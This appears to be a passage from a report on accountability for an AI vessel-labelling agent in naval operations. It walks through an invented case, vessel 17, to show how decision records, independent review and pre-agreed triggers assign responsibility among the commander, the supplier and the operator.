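The navy can prepare for an inquiry by recording the relevant decisions as people make them. In this invented example, the agent defers vessel 17 with 20 seconds left before a patrol boat acts on the vessel's label. The label stays "uncertain", and the vessel turns out to be hostile.

| Question | Entry for vessel 17 |
|---|---|
| Who set the threshold, and on what evidence? | The commander set it at 85% before the watch, relying on a test that included no fog. |
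| Which version of the agent was running? | The supplier had changed the confidence calculation two weeks earlier. Nobody repeated the test. |
| Who saw which warning, and when? | "Two readings missing, 55%" appeared on the operator's screen at 06:02. She opened it at 06:19. The commander received no alert. |
| Who could intervene? | The operator had the authority, but she had five open deferrals, all due by 06:22. The commander could have called a second operator. |
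| What did each person do? | She labelled two other vessels first and had three seconds left for this one. |
| What did she know about the agent? | Her training described it as reliable in all weather. |

The five deferrals needed eight seconds each, 40 in total, and she had 20. A log that contained only the warning and her failure to relabel the vessel would make her look negligent. The full record suggests that responsibility lies with the commander, who allowed five deferrals at once, and with whoever accepted the supplier's update without a test. She is still responsible for the order in which she handled the vessels if she could tell from the screen which was most urgent.

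The software should write these entries automatically, and nobody should be able to alter them later, though the operator should be able to add an explanation. The record has to cover the commander and the supplier as closely as the operator. Otherwise it becomes another way to monitor the person with the least influence over the system.

Someone independent of both the supplier and the operator's superiors should review the record every month and after each serious error or update. The reviewer should include a random sample of uneventful vessels, because a team that survives by luck leaves the same warning signs as one that doesn't. The navy can agree in advance on what will trigger a change (the limits are invented):

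| Finding in service | Who must act | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5% of deferrals leave the operator less than eight seconds | Commander | Reduce the number the agent may send at once or add an operator |
| Labels the agent rates at 90% are right less than 85% of the time | Supplier and testers | Recalibrate the agent and repeat the test before it labels vessels alone again |
| Warnings cover more vessels but catch a smaller share of errors per check | Supplier | Restore the earlier warning rule or show why the new one is better |
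| The operator's causal responsibility stays near zero | Commander | Find out whether she has useful information or is only approving labels, then change her role or her duties |
| An update changes the confidence score without notice | Head of procurement | Suspend the agent's authority to label vessels alone until testers approve the update |

The person named in the middle column signs the decision and gives a reason, including when the decision is to change nothing.
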